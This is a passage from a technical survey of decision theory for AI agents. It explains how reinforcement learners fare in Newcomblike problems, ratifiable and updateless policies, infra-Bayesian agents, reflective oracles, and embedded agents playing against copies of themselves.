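Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each situation, and DQN does this with a neural network. A2C and PPO adjust the action probabilities directly. All four did worse than a coin toss. They were general-purpose methods of the time, not designed for such problems, so their scores do not show how an agent that could reason about its own policy would fare. The scores do illustrate a weakness of learning from the rewards that follow each action. Pushing always earns 2 more than not pushing in a room with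 a button, and every action earns the same in a room without one, so comparing actions in the same room never counts against pushing.

Alexander and colleagues propose a modification, the "reality check", that helps in some other extended environments. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the past actions in its history. If so, it acts as usual, and otherwise it repeats its first action for ever. Real histories always pass the check, so the agent's behaviour in standard environments stays the same, but its behaviour in impossible situations becomes very easy to predict.

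One environment, for example, rewards an agent for acting as it would if all its past rewards had been zero. A learning agent's actions depend on its rewards, so the imaginary history with zero rewards soon contains actions the agent would not have taken. Once that history fails the reality check, the modified agent only has to learn to keep repeating its first action. Alexander and colleagues combined this environment with a pole-balancing task and ran DQN and PPO for 10,000 episodes. The reality check significantly improved both. It could not help with the Tempting Button, because the imaginary history there differs from the real one only in its last observation and so passes the check.

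Alexander and Pedersen (2022), in *Pseudo-visibility*, instead show the agent what it would have done. They consider a guard in a video game who loses points for reacting to a player he is supposed to ignore. A routine computes the action the guard's policy would choose if he could not see the player, and adds that action to his observation. An ordinary learner can then discover that taking the displayed action avoids the penalty. Alexander and Pedersen argue this informally, without an experiment. In the Tempting Button, a similar display would show the agent why it incurs losses in empty rooms, but no action there could avoid them, and pushing the button would still bring a reward whenever one appeared.

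### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues explain more generally what such learners can and cannot learn. They define a Newcomblike decision process as a Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities may also depend on the policy. These processes are narrower than extended environments, which can test the agent on any history.

A value-based learner, such as Q-learning, estimates the future reward from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Let q_π(a | s) be the true expected reward from taking action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. A policy π is ratifiable if every action it might take in a state has the highest q_π in that state. The agent then cannot gain by deviating from π while the environment still responds to π.

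The term "ratifiable" comes from philosophy, where a decision is ratifiable if the act still looks best when the agent supposes she has decided on it. Joyce's assassin meets this condition when she is 40 per cent likely to shoot, because her two options are then equally good.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the policy but cannot foresee the outcome of a random choice. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the opaque box is full with probability p, independently of what the agent then does:

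q_π(one-box) = 10p

q_π(two-box) = 10p + 5

The value of the policy is p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p. The best policy is therefore to always one-box, which earns 10. But two-boxing has the higher q_π for every p, so the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns 5.

Suppose a learner keeps trying every action, but in the long run almost always takes the one with the highest estimate. If its policy settles down, the environment's response does too, and the estimates approach q_π. If another action were better than the ones the learner usually takes, its estimate would end up higher, and the learner would switch to it. Bell and colleagues use this argument to prove that such a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. The proof covers Q-learning and several related methods, if the learning rates are suitable and the environment's response changes continuously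 with the policy. The learner therefore cannot converge to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, although a learner that stops exploring can, because it no longer finds out that two-boxing pays more.

This result depends on what the predictor can foresee. If it forecasts each action with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot surprise it by randomising, one-boxing is usually followed by a large reward. Bell and colleagues point out that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent this version, so a standard learner would learn to one-box.

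In other problems, the ratifiable policy is the best one, but the learner cannot reach it. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Death has predicted his policy and waits in the city where he is more likely to be, or more precisely, chooses each city with the same probability as he does. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. If the man stays with probability p, staying is worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing 10p, so his policy has the value

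p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p)

The best policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2, which is worth 5. It is also the only ratifiable policy, because under any other policy one city is safer than the other.

The common ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated reward except for a small probability ε of exploring, so it can never choose the two cities with equal probability. With ε = 0.01, its expected reward on each round is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.2. When it learns that the city it usually chooses is dangerous, it switches to the other, but Death's probabilities switch too. It may spend half its time in each city over the long run and still die nearly every time, because Death responds to its current policy and not to its average behaviour.

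Softmax learners, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their estimates, can do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5. The best policy in that version, and the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

Every Newcomblike decision process that responds continuously to the policy has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may not converge to one. Bell and colleagues constructed a process with three actions that repels softmax learners from its only ratifiable policy, and proved that these learners almost surely never converge. They suspect that the same is true of rock-paper-scissors when a loss scores −10, a win scores 1 and the opponent plays each move as often as the learner does. In their simulations of this game, ε-greedy learners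 went through longer and longer cycles, though nobody has proved that this continues forever.

### A node for the policy

The learners in these examples compare actions while keeping the environment's response to the policy fixed. To represent the alternative of changing the policy itself, we need a causal graph that distinguishes it from the action. MacDermott and colleagues do this with mechanised causal graphs. These give each ordinary variable a second variable, its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism of an action is the agent's policy. In Newcomb's problem, the relevant part of the graph is:

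| Variable | Direct causes |
|---|---|
| Policy | none in the model |
| Mechanism of the prediction | policy |
| Prediction | mechanism of the prediction |
| Action | policy |
| Payoff | prediction and action |

The policy affects the payoff through both the action and the prediction. Conditioning on the action gives evidence about the prediction, but intervening on the action does not. Intervening on the policy changes both the action and the prediction.

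The distinction between policy and action becomes more important when the agent observes the prediction. In Transparent Newcomb, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. The condition has to specify a full box because, if the predictor forecast the agent's actual action, an agent could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the second was full and only the second when it was empty. The graph would also contain a loop, because the prediction would affect the action and the action would determine the prediction.

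The evidential and causal rules both tell an agent who sees the million to take the extra $1,000 too, as they would if the agent had looked into the opaque box in the original problem. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, agents who follow this advice rarely see a full box and average $11,000, the same as two-boxers in the original problem. Agents who take only the million when they see it, and both boxes when they don't, average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

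To recommend the more profitable policy, a rule has to evaluate policies and also ignore the fact that the agent has seen the million. If she evaluates policies only for cases where the box is full, two-boxing still comes out $1,000 ahead. MacDermott and colleagues call rules that meet both conditions "updateless", because they do not update on what the agent observes. The rules give these recommendations:

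| Rule | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Causal | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateless evidential | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | one-box | one-box | defect |
| Functional | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Functional decision theory intervenes on the policy and assumes that the policies of all copies of the program change with it. An agent following the updateless causal rule defects against a copy of itself because physically changing its own policy would leave the copy's unchanged.

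The updateless evidential and causal rules need the same kinds of data as the ordinary ones, but about policies instead of actions. Functional decision theory relies on interventions on logical facts, which nobody knows how to test. MacDermott and colleagues think the updateless evidential rule is probably an adequate substitute. As far as they can tell, the two give different answers only in problems that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion.

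### Choosing the policy in advance

Updateless rules use what *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* calls policy selection. The agent chooses the best mapping from observations to actions, then takes the action it prescribes for the observation she receives. Policy selection never does worse than updating when judged before any observation arrives, because the agent can choose the mapping that an updating agent would follow. An agent who updates can do worse, because she cannot always carry out the best policy. Policy selection is one of the two main ideas behind the updateless decision theory that Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

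Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the advantage with blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer releases a computer virus only if he predicts that his victim will pay him to stop it. Someone who would refuse even after the release is a poor target. An agent who waits until the virus is active to decide may pay because it costs less than the damage, and the blackmailer targets her because he predicts this.

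The policy that is best in advance can be hard to defend when the time comes to act. In a case called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks a woman for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided that she would have paid had it landed heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. But once she has seen heads, she knows that she will get nothing for her money. Under policy selection, she should pay anyway. A critic can reply that the calculation shows only that she should have committed herself to paying before the toss, as with the contract in Newcomb's problem.

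How far in advance she chooses her policy may also matter. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a predictor that bases its prediction on a person's DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist who chooses a policy at any later time will still two-box, because the policy cannot affect the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues' result for the updateless causal rule does not apply to this predictor, because in their graph the policy affects the prediction.

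### Perhaps the agent is the simulation

Cooper and colleagues examine a way to keep causal reasoning about single actions and still justify the policy that is best in advance. A predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent. If the simulation is accurate, she cannot tell whether she is the real agent or the simulated one. If she is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the box for the real agent. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. With a probability of 1/2 for each, one-boxing is better by

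0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

If an agent cares about how much money the real agent gets even when she is the simulated one, one-boxing is better as long as her probability of being simulated exceeds 1/1,001.

A less reliable predictor could toss a coin first. On heads, it fills the box at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. It is right 75 per cent of the time. The agent could be real after heads, real after tails or simulated after tails. Thirding gives each position probability 1/3, which makes one-boxing better by about $332,667. Halfing keeps heads at 1/2 and gives the other two positions 1/4 each, which makes one-boxing better by $249,250. One-boxing is better either way, but Cooper and colleagues use thirding because it guarantees that the policy that is best in advance is also ratifiable in problems where all the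 dependence comes from exact copies.

Most predictors do not run exact copies of people, so Cooper and colleagues ask when an agent can reason as if they did. In one of their examples, Dorothea is playing a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora. If Dorothea's policy is to cooperate with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

The same probability would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Dorothea can therefore assign some probability to being one of those simulations. An exact model of this kind exists whenever the dependence can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with only non-negative coefficients. If the dependence is only differentiable, a model accurate for small changes to the agent's policy is enough.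 In both cases, the policy that is best in advance is ratifiable.

Other policies may be ratifiable too. Suppose Theodora makes her decision twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. The payoffs to Dorothea are 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Her policy is then worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². Three policies are ratifiable:

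| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Value in advance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best possible, and the middle one is the worst. If Dorothea expects to follow the worst policy, causal reasoning gives her no reason to change her mind, even when she allows that she may be a simulation. This approach therefore permits the best policy without always selecting it, so she still needs policy selection or some other rule to choose between the policies it permits.

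It also fails for some environments that respond abruptly, such as a predictor that treats an agent that is certain to one-box differently from one that does so with probability 0.999. Cooper and colleagues prove that for at least one problem with a discontinuous response, no reasonable beliefs about which copy the agent is can make the best policy ratifiable. By their definition, reasonable beliefs give some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, give none to being in a situation that cannot occur, and treat the agent's choice as making the same choice more likely for an exact copy.

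### Preparing for the worst case

An agent may also have no good basis for assigning probabilities to the ways its environment could respond. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, is a theory for this situation. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version of an infra-Bayesian agent. Suppose a slot machine has two arms, and all we know is that the first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change every round, perhaps because an opponent controls them. The agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees at least a 0.4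 probability of a payout. It does so even if the first has been paying more, since that could be a lure.

Each hypothesis in the agent's set evaluates a policy by the formula

value = λ · E[total reward] + b

Here E is the expected value under a probability distribution over histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent adds their contribution to b instead of discarding it, and then rescales the values. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan that looked best at the start, which is also the purpose of updateless decision theory. If the agent has probabilities for some hypotheses, it can average over them as usual. With only one hypothesis in the set, it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent, which Aryal and colleagues confirmed in simulations.

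They then tested it on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor has accuracy α. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), so the policy is worth

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 1 changes this value by 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55. The agent correctly one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it.

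Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknowns about which to assume the worst. Any agent that compared policies by this formula would have made the same choices, so the result supports policy selection more than worst-case evaluation. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an evidential agent would also one-box here, but they object that it misrepresents the causes.

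Worst-case evaluation matters more when the agent does not know what the predictor has forecast. In the wider theory, the agent can keep a separate hypothesis for each policy that a perfect predictor might have forecast. If her action contradicts the forecast under a hypothesis, she gives that impossible outcome the highest value, so it is never the worst case. In the original Newcomb's problem, the worst case is then $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

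This method fails in Transparent Newcomb. Suppose the agent plans to take only the big box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. Under one hypothesis, the predictor expects her to take both boxes when the big one is full, so it leaves the big box empty and she never has a chance to prove it wrong. Her worst case is therefore $1,000, the same as if she planned always to take both, and she is indifferent between a policy that would earn $1,000,000 and one that earns $1,000. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake and the game repeats often enough, she can prove the prediction wrong, and the method favors the better policy.

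Another experiment by Aryal and colleagues measures the benefits and costs of caution. One arm of a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a "risky" world the better arm occasionally loses 1,000. The table shows the median regret, which is how much less an agent is expected to earn than one that knows which world it is in:

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret |
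|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian, expects 99 per cent | 9.6 |
| 99 per cent | Bayesian, expects 1 per cent | 609.6 |
| 1 per cent | infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1 per cent | Bayesian, expects 1 per cent | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the losses of a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but did no better than one with an accurate prior. In mostly safe worlds, it gave up a good deal of reward to avoid a rare danger. The program handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and a small set of hypotheses. Its guarantees allow regret to grow in proportion to time, so they do not ensure that the agent eventually learns to act well.

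### Environments that respond to the method

An environment may respond to how an agent makes decisions as well as to its policy. Alexander and colleagues describe an environment that copies a learning agent, halves the copy's learning rate and rewards the original for acting as the copy would. The environment has to inspect the agent's program, because the policy alone does not determine the learning rate.

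*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a harsher example, the "mind police", in which a powerful being destroys every agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory. An agent using that theory cannot save itself by reasoning more carefully within it, even if an agent with a different theory would have chosen the same actions and survived. Since the being could target any decision theory, including an updateless or infra-Bayesian one, no decision theory can be best in every environment. Comparing decision theories therefore requires specifying what the environment may respond to. If the environment may respond only to the policy, two agents with the same policy are treated the same, which rules out the mind police.

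## Agents that must predict a world containing themselves

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy is given, so the agent does not have to work out how the predictor reasons. The agent has no such figure for most other agents. If they learn and plan as well as it does, predicting them involves predicting what they expect it to do. A Bayesian agent often cannot do this, because its hypotheses do not include agents like itself.

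### The grain-of-truth problem

AIXI considers only computable environments, and no program can compute AIXI's actions, so it assigns zero probability to a world that contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs play a game, each one's prior excludes the world it is in.

An agent's prior has a grain of truth if it gives the true world some positive probability. Like AIXI's prior, the priors of agents with far simpler hypotheses often lack a grain of truth. Suppose two players know the rules of a game, and each has a list of policies that the other might follow. The first player's best response to her list may be missing from the second player's list. If he adds it, his beliefs change, and his new best response may be missing from her list. Meulemans and colleagues describe the solution as a fixed point, a set of hypotheses that already contains the best responses to it.

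Small sets like this are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The policy π_t cooperates until step t, or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever.

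Suppose a player knows that her opponent will start defecting at step 10. If she is reasonably patient, she should start defecting at step 9. She then earns 1 instead of 3/4 at that step and loses nothing afterwards, because both will be defecting anyway. Her best response is therefore π_9, which is in the set. Leike and colleagues say that the best response stays in the set whatever probabilities she gives to the policies.

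The property no longer holds if we add one more policy, tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected may now want to cooperate again, in case her opponent is playing tit for tat, but no policy in the enlarged set defects first and later returns to cooperation.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a Bayesian agent's predictions along its actual history converge to the true probabilities if its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true world a positive probability w. The agent's total expected prediction loss, compared with someone who knew the truth, is then at most log₂(1/w) bits over all time. This bound is about 10 bits for w = 1/1,000, and it would be infinite if w were 0.

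Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used this convergence in 1993 to explain how players might reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own policy. They proved that if Bayesian players in a repeated game each have a grain of truth about the others, their play gets arbitrarily close to that of an approximate equilibrium. Neither result covers two AIXIs, though one might still predict the other well if some computable policy happens to behave in nearly the same way as the other.

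Later work showed that a set of hypotheses cannot satisfy all of several attractive conditions and still have a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) dates the first substantial solution to 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

### Reflective oracles

An agent can predict another agent by running its program. If two agents do this to each other, each simulation has to include the other agent's simulation, and so on without end, so neither finishes. One solution uses reflective oracles, which Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015.

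In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program, including questions that no program could answer alone. The best-known example reports whether a given program will ever stop, but it cannot do this for programs that consult it. Determining whether those programs stop requires a second, stronger oracle, programs that consult the second require a third, and so on. A reflective oracle answers a different kind of question, including about programs that consult it.

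A query consists of a program T, an input x and a number p. The program may toss coins, and it outputs 0 or 1. The question is whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This last rule prevents a paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1.

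Suppose instead that the oracle answers yes with probability q, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 1/2, then 1 − q is above 1/2, and the rules require the oracle to always answer yes. If q is above 1/2, they require it to always answer no. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 with probability 1/2, and the rules allow a random answer. If the program had asked about 0.7, the oracle would have to answer yes 30 per cent of the time. By varying p, the probability it asks about, a program can estimate its own output probability as closely as it likes, but it can never establish the exact value and act against it.

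Some programs run forever without producing an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for p below 0.3 and no for p above 0.5, but it can give either answer in between. It can therefore assign the missing 0.2 to either output, so that the probabilities sum to 1, and it answers every program consistently with that choice.

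Leike and colleagues constructed a reflective oracle, which the original existence proof had not done. Their oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a computer can approach its answers through a series of guesses. At stage k, their search covers the first k queries, runs each program for at most k steps and rounds the answers to multiples of 2^(−k). It extends a set of answers while they remain consistent and backtracks when they do not. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the search eventually stops revising its early choices.

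A reflective oracle cannot determine whether an arbitrary program will stop. If it could, a program could compute the oracle's answer about its own behavior and then do the opposite.

### Agents inside their own hypothesis class

Leike and colleagues studied a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are all the environments that a program with access to a reflective oracle can simulate. They proved that the weighted average of these environments, which the agent uses to make predictions, is itself one of them. They also proved that for any of these environments, a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy.

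To choose between actions α and β, whose values V lie between 0 and 1, the agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

It then asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the answer is yes and the agent takes α. Without the oracle, the agent could get stuck on a tie, since it can't confirm that two values are equal by approximating them more and more closely. With the oracle, a tie produces an arbitrary answer, which is harmless because both actions are optimal.

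A program with the oracle can run such an agent, so each agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain several of them. This solves the grain-of-truth problem for a class of policies that includes every computable one. If the agents know the game and each other's policies, the same method gives a Nash equilibrium for any computable game.

Agents that also have to learn the rules can still play badly. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins if the coins match, and otherwise the second wins. Suppose the first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds, though the second could win all of them by repeating tails, tails, heads.

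But suppose each player begins almost certain that she will never be rewarded again if she departs from her routine. Each wins often enough that the risk never seems worth taking, so neither finds out that she is wrong. Leike and colleagues proved that some priors lead to this outcome, even though they give the true world positive probability.

Thompson sampling avoids the trap because acting on hypotheses drawn at random makes an agent explore. In any computable game where all the agents use it, the probability that each is within any fixed margin of its best response converges to 1. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two such agents may still settle on permanent defection in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since that is also a Nash equilibrium.

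Exploration is unnecessary if the players know the game and see each other's moves, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had stated without proof that the theorem applies in this case, and they supplied the proof. They also showed that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian. A Bayesian never has a reason to randomize, but their players can end up behaving randomly, as equilibrium in matching pennies requires, because the oracle's answers can be random when two actions are equally good. All of this assumes that the players share one oracle.

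### Predicting one's own actions

These agents predict the other players but need no beliefs about their own future actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, has one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own policy. It picks the best current action on the assumption that it will later act as it predicts, rather than planning its whole future. As it learns to predict the choices it makes this way, its predicted future includes them, so it effectively looks further ahead.

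Catt et al. proved that Self-AIXI comes to act as well as AIXI under certain assumptions. One assumption is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses include its actual policy. Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. have since shown how to satisfy this with reflective oracles. Another assumption limits how much worse Self-AIXI's predicted behaviour may become after an unusual action. Meulemans et al. adapted this assumption to their own agents and found that it fails when the agents weight hypotheses by simplicity.

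Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself and its environment are independent. Its actions are evidence only about its policy, and its percepts only about the environment. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, removes this separation by predicting the whole history of actions and percepts as a single sequence, using one mixture of programs weighted by simplicity. It then uses the resulting probabilities for percepts to plan.

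The disadvantage is that a hypothesis must now predict the actions too. Suppose each action is 0 or 1 and the percept always repeats it. One hypothesis predicts the copying with certainty but gives each action probability 0.5, so it gives each step probability 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Another gives each action that occurs probability 0.9 but gives copying a probability of only 0.8, so it gives each step probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second gains weight relative to the first at every step, although it predicts percepts less well. In ordinary AIXI, hypotheses take the actions as inputs and don't have to predict them, so the first would gain weight relative to the second.

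Joint AIXI also considers a program that combines the better half of each hypothesis, so it would not fail in this simple case. But Wyeth and Hutter used earlier work on sequence prediction to prove that, for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the percept will repeat the action. The probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts falls towards zero, while the probability ordinary AIXI assigns stays above a fixed positive number. No program can generate this sequence of actions.

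A small correction, normalising the mixture's probabilities, removes this failure. Some programs in the mixture stop producing output, so the probabilities of the next symbol may add up to less than 1. Normalising rescales them to add up to 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter proved that with normalisation, joint AIXI's predictions become correct in any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

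The proof of failure does not show that joint AIXI would behave badly, and nobody knows whether it learns to act well in ordinary environments. Its actions fall outside its own hypotheses, as AIXI's do, so Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about them and assumed the worst case, a sequence of actions that misleads it. But joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce that sequence.

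Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that keeps the joint hypotheses but updates their weights only by how well they predict percepts. Up to a constant factor, it gives every sequence of percepts at least as much probability as either ordinary AIXI or joint AIXI does. It can therefore learn the copying environment whatever actions the agent takes.

### Beliefs about universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues, gives agents joint beliefs about themselves and their surroundings and restores the grain of truth. Each of its hypotheses is a universe λ, which assigns probability λ(a | h) to the agent's next action and λ(e | h, a) to the percept that follows. The universe plays much the same role as the hidden state s in the models of Everitt and colleagues, where the agent's action is evidence about s.

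An agent with weight w(λ | h) on each universe updates it twice per step, first on its action and then on its percept:

w(λ | h, a) ∝ w(λ | h) · λ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) ∝ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

A dualistic Bayesian agent makes only the second update. The first update matters when the agent's policy and its environment are correlated under the prior, for example when the universe contains a copy of the agent. If the policy and environment are independent under the prior, the two kinds of agent behave identically.

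The agent plans with the action-evidential rule, so every action must have positive probability. Including one universe in which actions are random is enough to ensure this.

An agent that must predict a world containing itself has a grain of truth only if its hypotheses include the universe that contains it. Meulemans and colleagues achieve this by extending reflective oracles to universes. They also prove that an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, exists. It is a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult. In both cases, the agents consider all computable universes and favour simple ones.

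### The twin prisoner's dilemma

An agent is about to play a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs to the agent:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

If the copy's action is fixed, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating, whichever action that is. If the agent is certain that the copy will do the same as it does, cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

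An agent that is unsure about its opponent falls somewhere in between. Suppose it gives probability α to facing an identical copy and 1 − α to facing a player whose policy comes independently from the same prior. Let c be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior cooperates. Then

V(cooperate) = 2 · [α + (1 − α)c]

V(defect) = 1 + 2(1 − α)c

Cooperating is worth 2α − 1 more than defecting, so the agent should cooperate if α is above 1/2, whatever c is. With α = 0.6 and c = 0.5, for example, cooperating is worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4.

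If the game repeats, a lower α may be enough. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents that care only about the current round and do not know that they are identical. Both start by defecting if α is below 1/2. Each round in which they act alike is evidence that they are copies. After k rounds of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

α / (α + (1 − α)m_k)

where m_k is the prior probability that a policy would have defected in all k rounds. The table uses α = 0.2 and invented values of m_k:

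| Rounds of mutual defection | m_k | Probability of a copy | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.45 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |

These agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. If m_k never fell below 0.3, because many policies in the prior always defect, cooperation would require α to exceed 0.3 / 1.3, or about 0.23, and the same agents would defect forever.

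The outcome therefore depends on the prior. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a simplicity prior always correlates the agent's policy with its environment to some degree. The shorter description makes identical agents more likely than any particular pair of different ones, but there are far more pairs of different agents. Whether identical or different agents are more likely overall depends on details such as the choice of programming language, so simplicity alone does not guarantee cooperation.

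### Embedded equilibria

An agent that is certain to cooperate cannot condition on defecting, just as Emmy could not condition on taking the five-dollar bill. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by taking a limit. They assume the agent believes that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, and then let ε shrink to zero. For every positive ε, the other player is certain to match the agent's action, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. These values stay the same in the limit.

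In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its beliefs, including limits of this kind, and those beliefs assign the right probabilities to everything that actually happens. Mutual cooperation between the twins meets both conditions. Mutual defection also meets them if each twin believes that the other would defect regardless.

The equilibrium depends on beliefs about actions that neither agent takes. If the agent had given probability ε to defecting alone instead of to mutual defection, it would still become certain that both will cooperate as ε goes to 0. But it would expect a payoff of 3 from defecting, so cooperation would no longer be its best response. Watching two agents that always cooperate cannot show which belief is right.

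An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with a shared probability distribution over possible universes. The distribution might reflect genetic kinship, or a designer's decision to train agents against copies of themselves. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium under a distribution that keeps the other players' policies fixed. Mutual cooperation between the twins is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium either, because a player considering a deviation from a correlated equilibrium assumes that the others will not change their parts.

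Meulemans and colleagues proved a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if they know their own payoffs, see each other's actions and have a grain of truth. If they also share a prior over universes, their play approaches that of an approximate embedded equilibrium.

### Computation, evidence and untested beliefs

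Wyeth and Hutter regard the assumption of unlimited computation as the one serious limitation of agents built on reflective oracles. An agent that can compute whatever it needs has no use for a faster or cleverer successor, so the theory does not explain how a real agent would improve itself. In the theory's favour, a limit-computable oracle gives these agents a procedure that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer. For AIXI with an infinite planning horizon, only versions that may fall slightly short of the best policy are known to be limit-computable. Neither result gives a useful bound on how long a good answer would take.

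A causal decision theorist will object that each twin gives up a guaranteed gain of 1 by cooperating, since neither twin's action affects the other's. Meulemans and colleagues reply that similarities between agents are common, because AI systems may come from the same base model, organisms share genes, and different agents often find the same solution to a problem. They also prove that joint beliefs about oneself and the environment predict at least as well, on average, as the corresponding separate beliefs.

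This supports joint beliefs more than it supports evidential choice. A causal theorist can use her own habits to predict her twin and still deny that she should base her choice on what it indicates. The proof also averages over the agent's own prior, and by that standard any Bayesian's beliefs look best. Under the rule that makes twins cooperate, people should also avoid petting the kitten in the toxoplasmosis problem.

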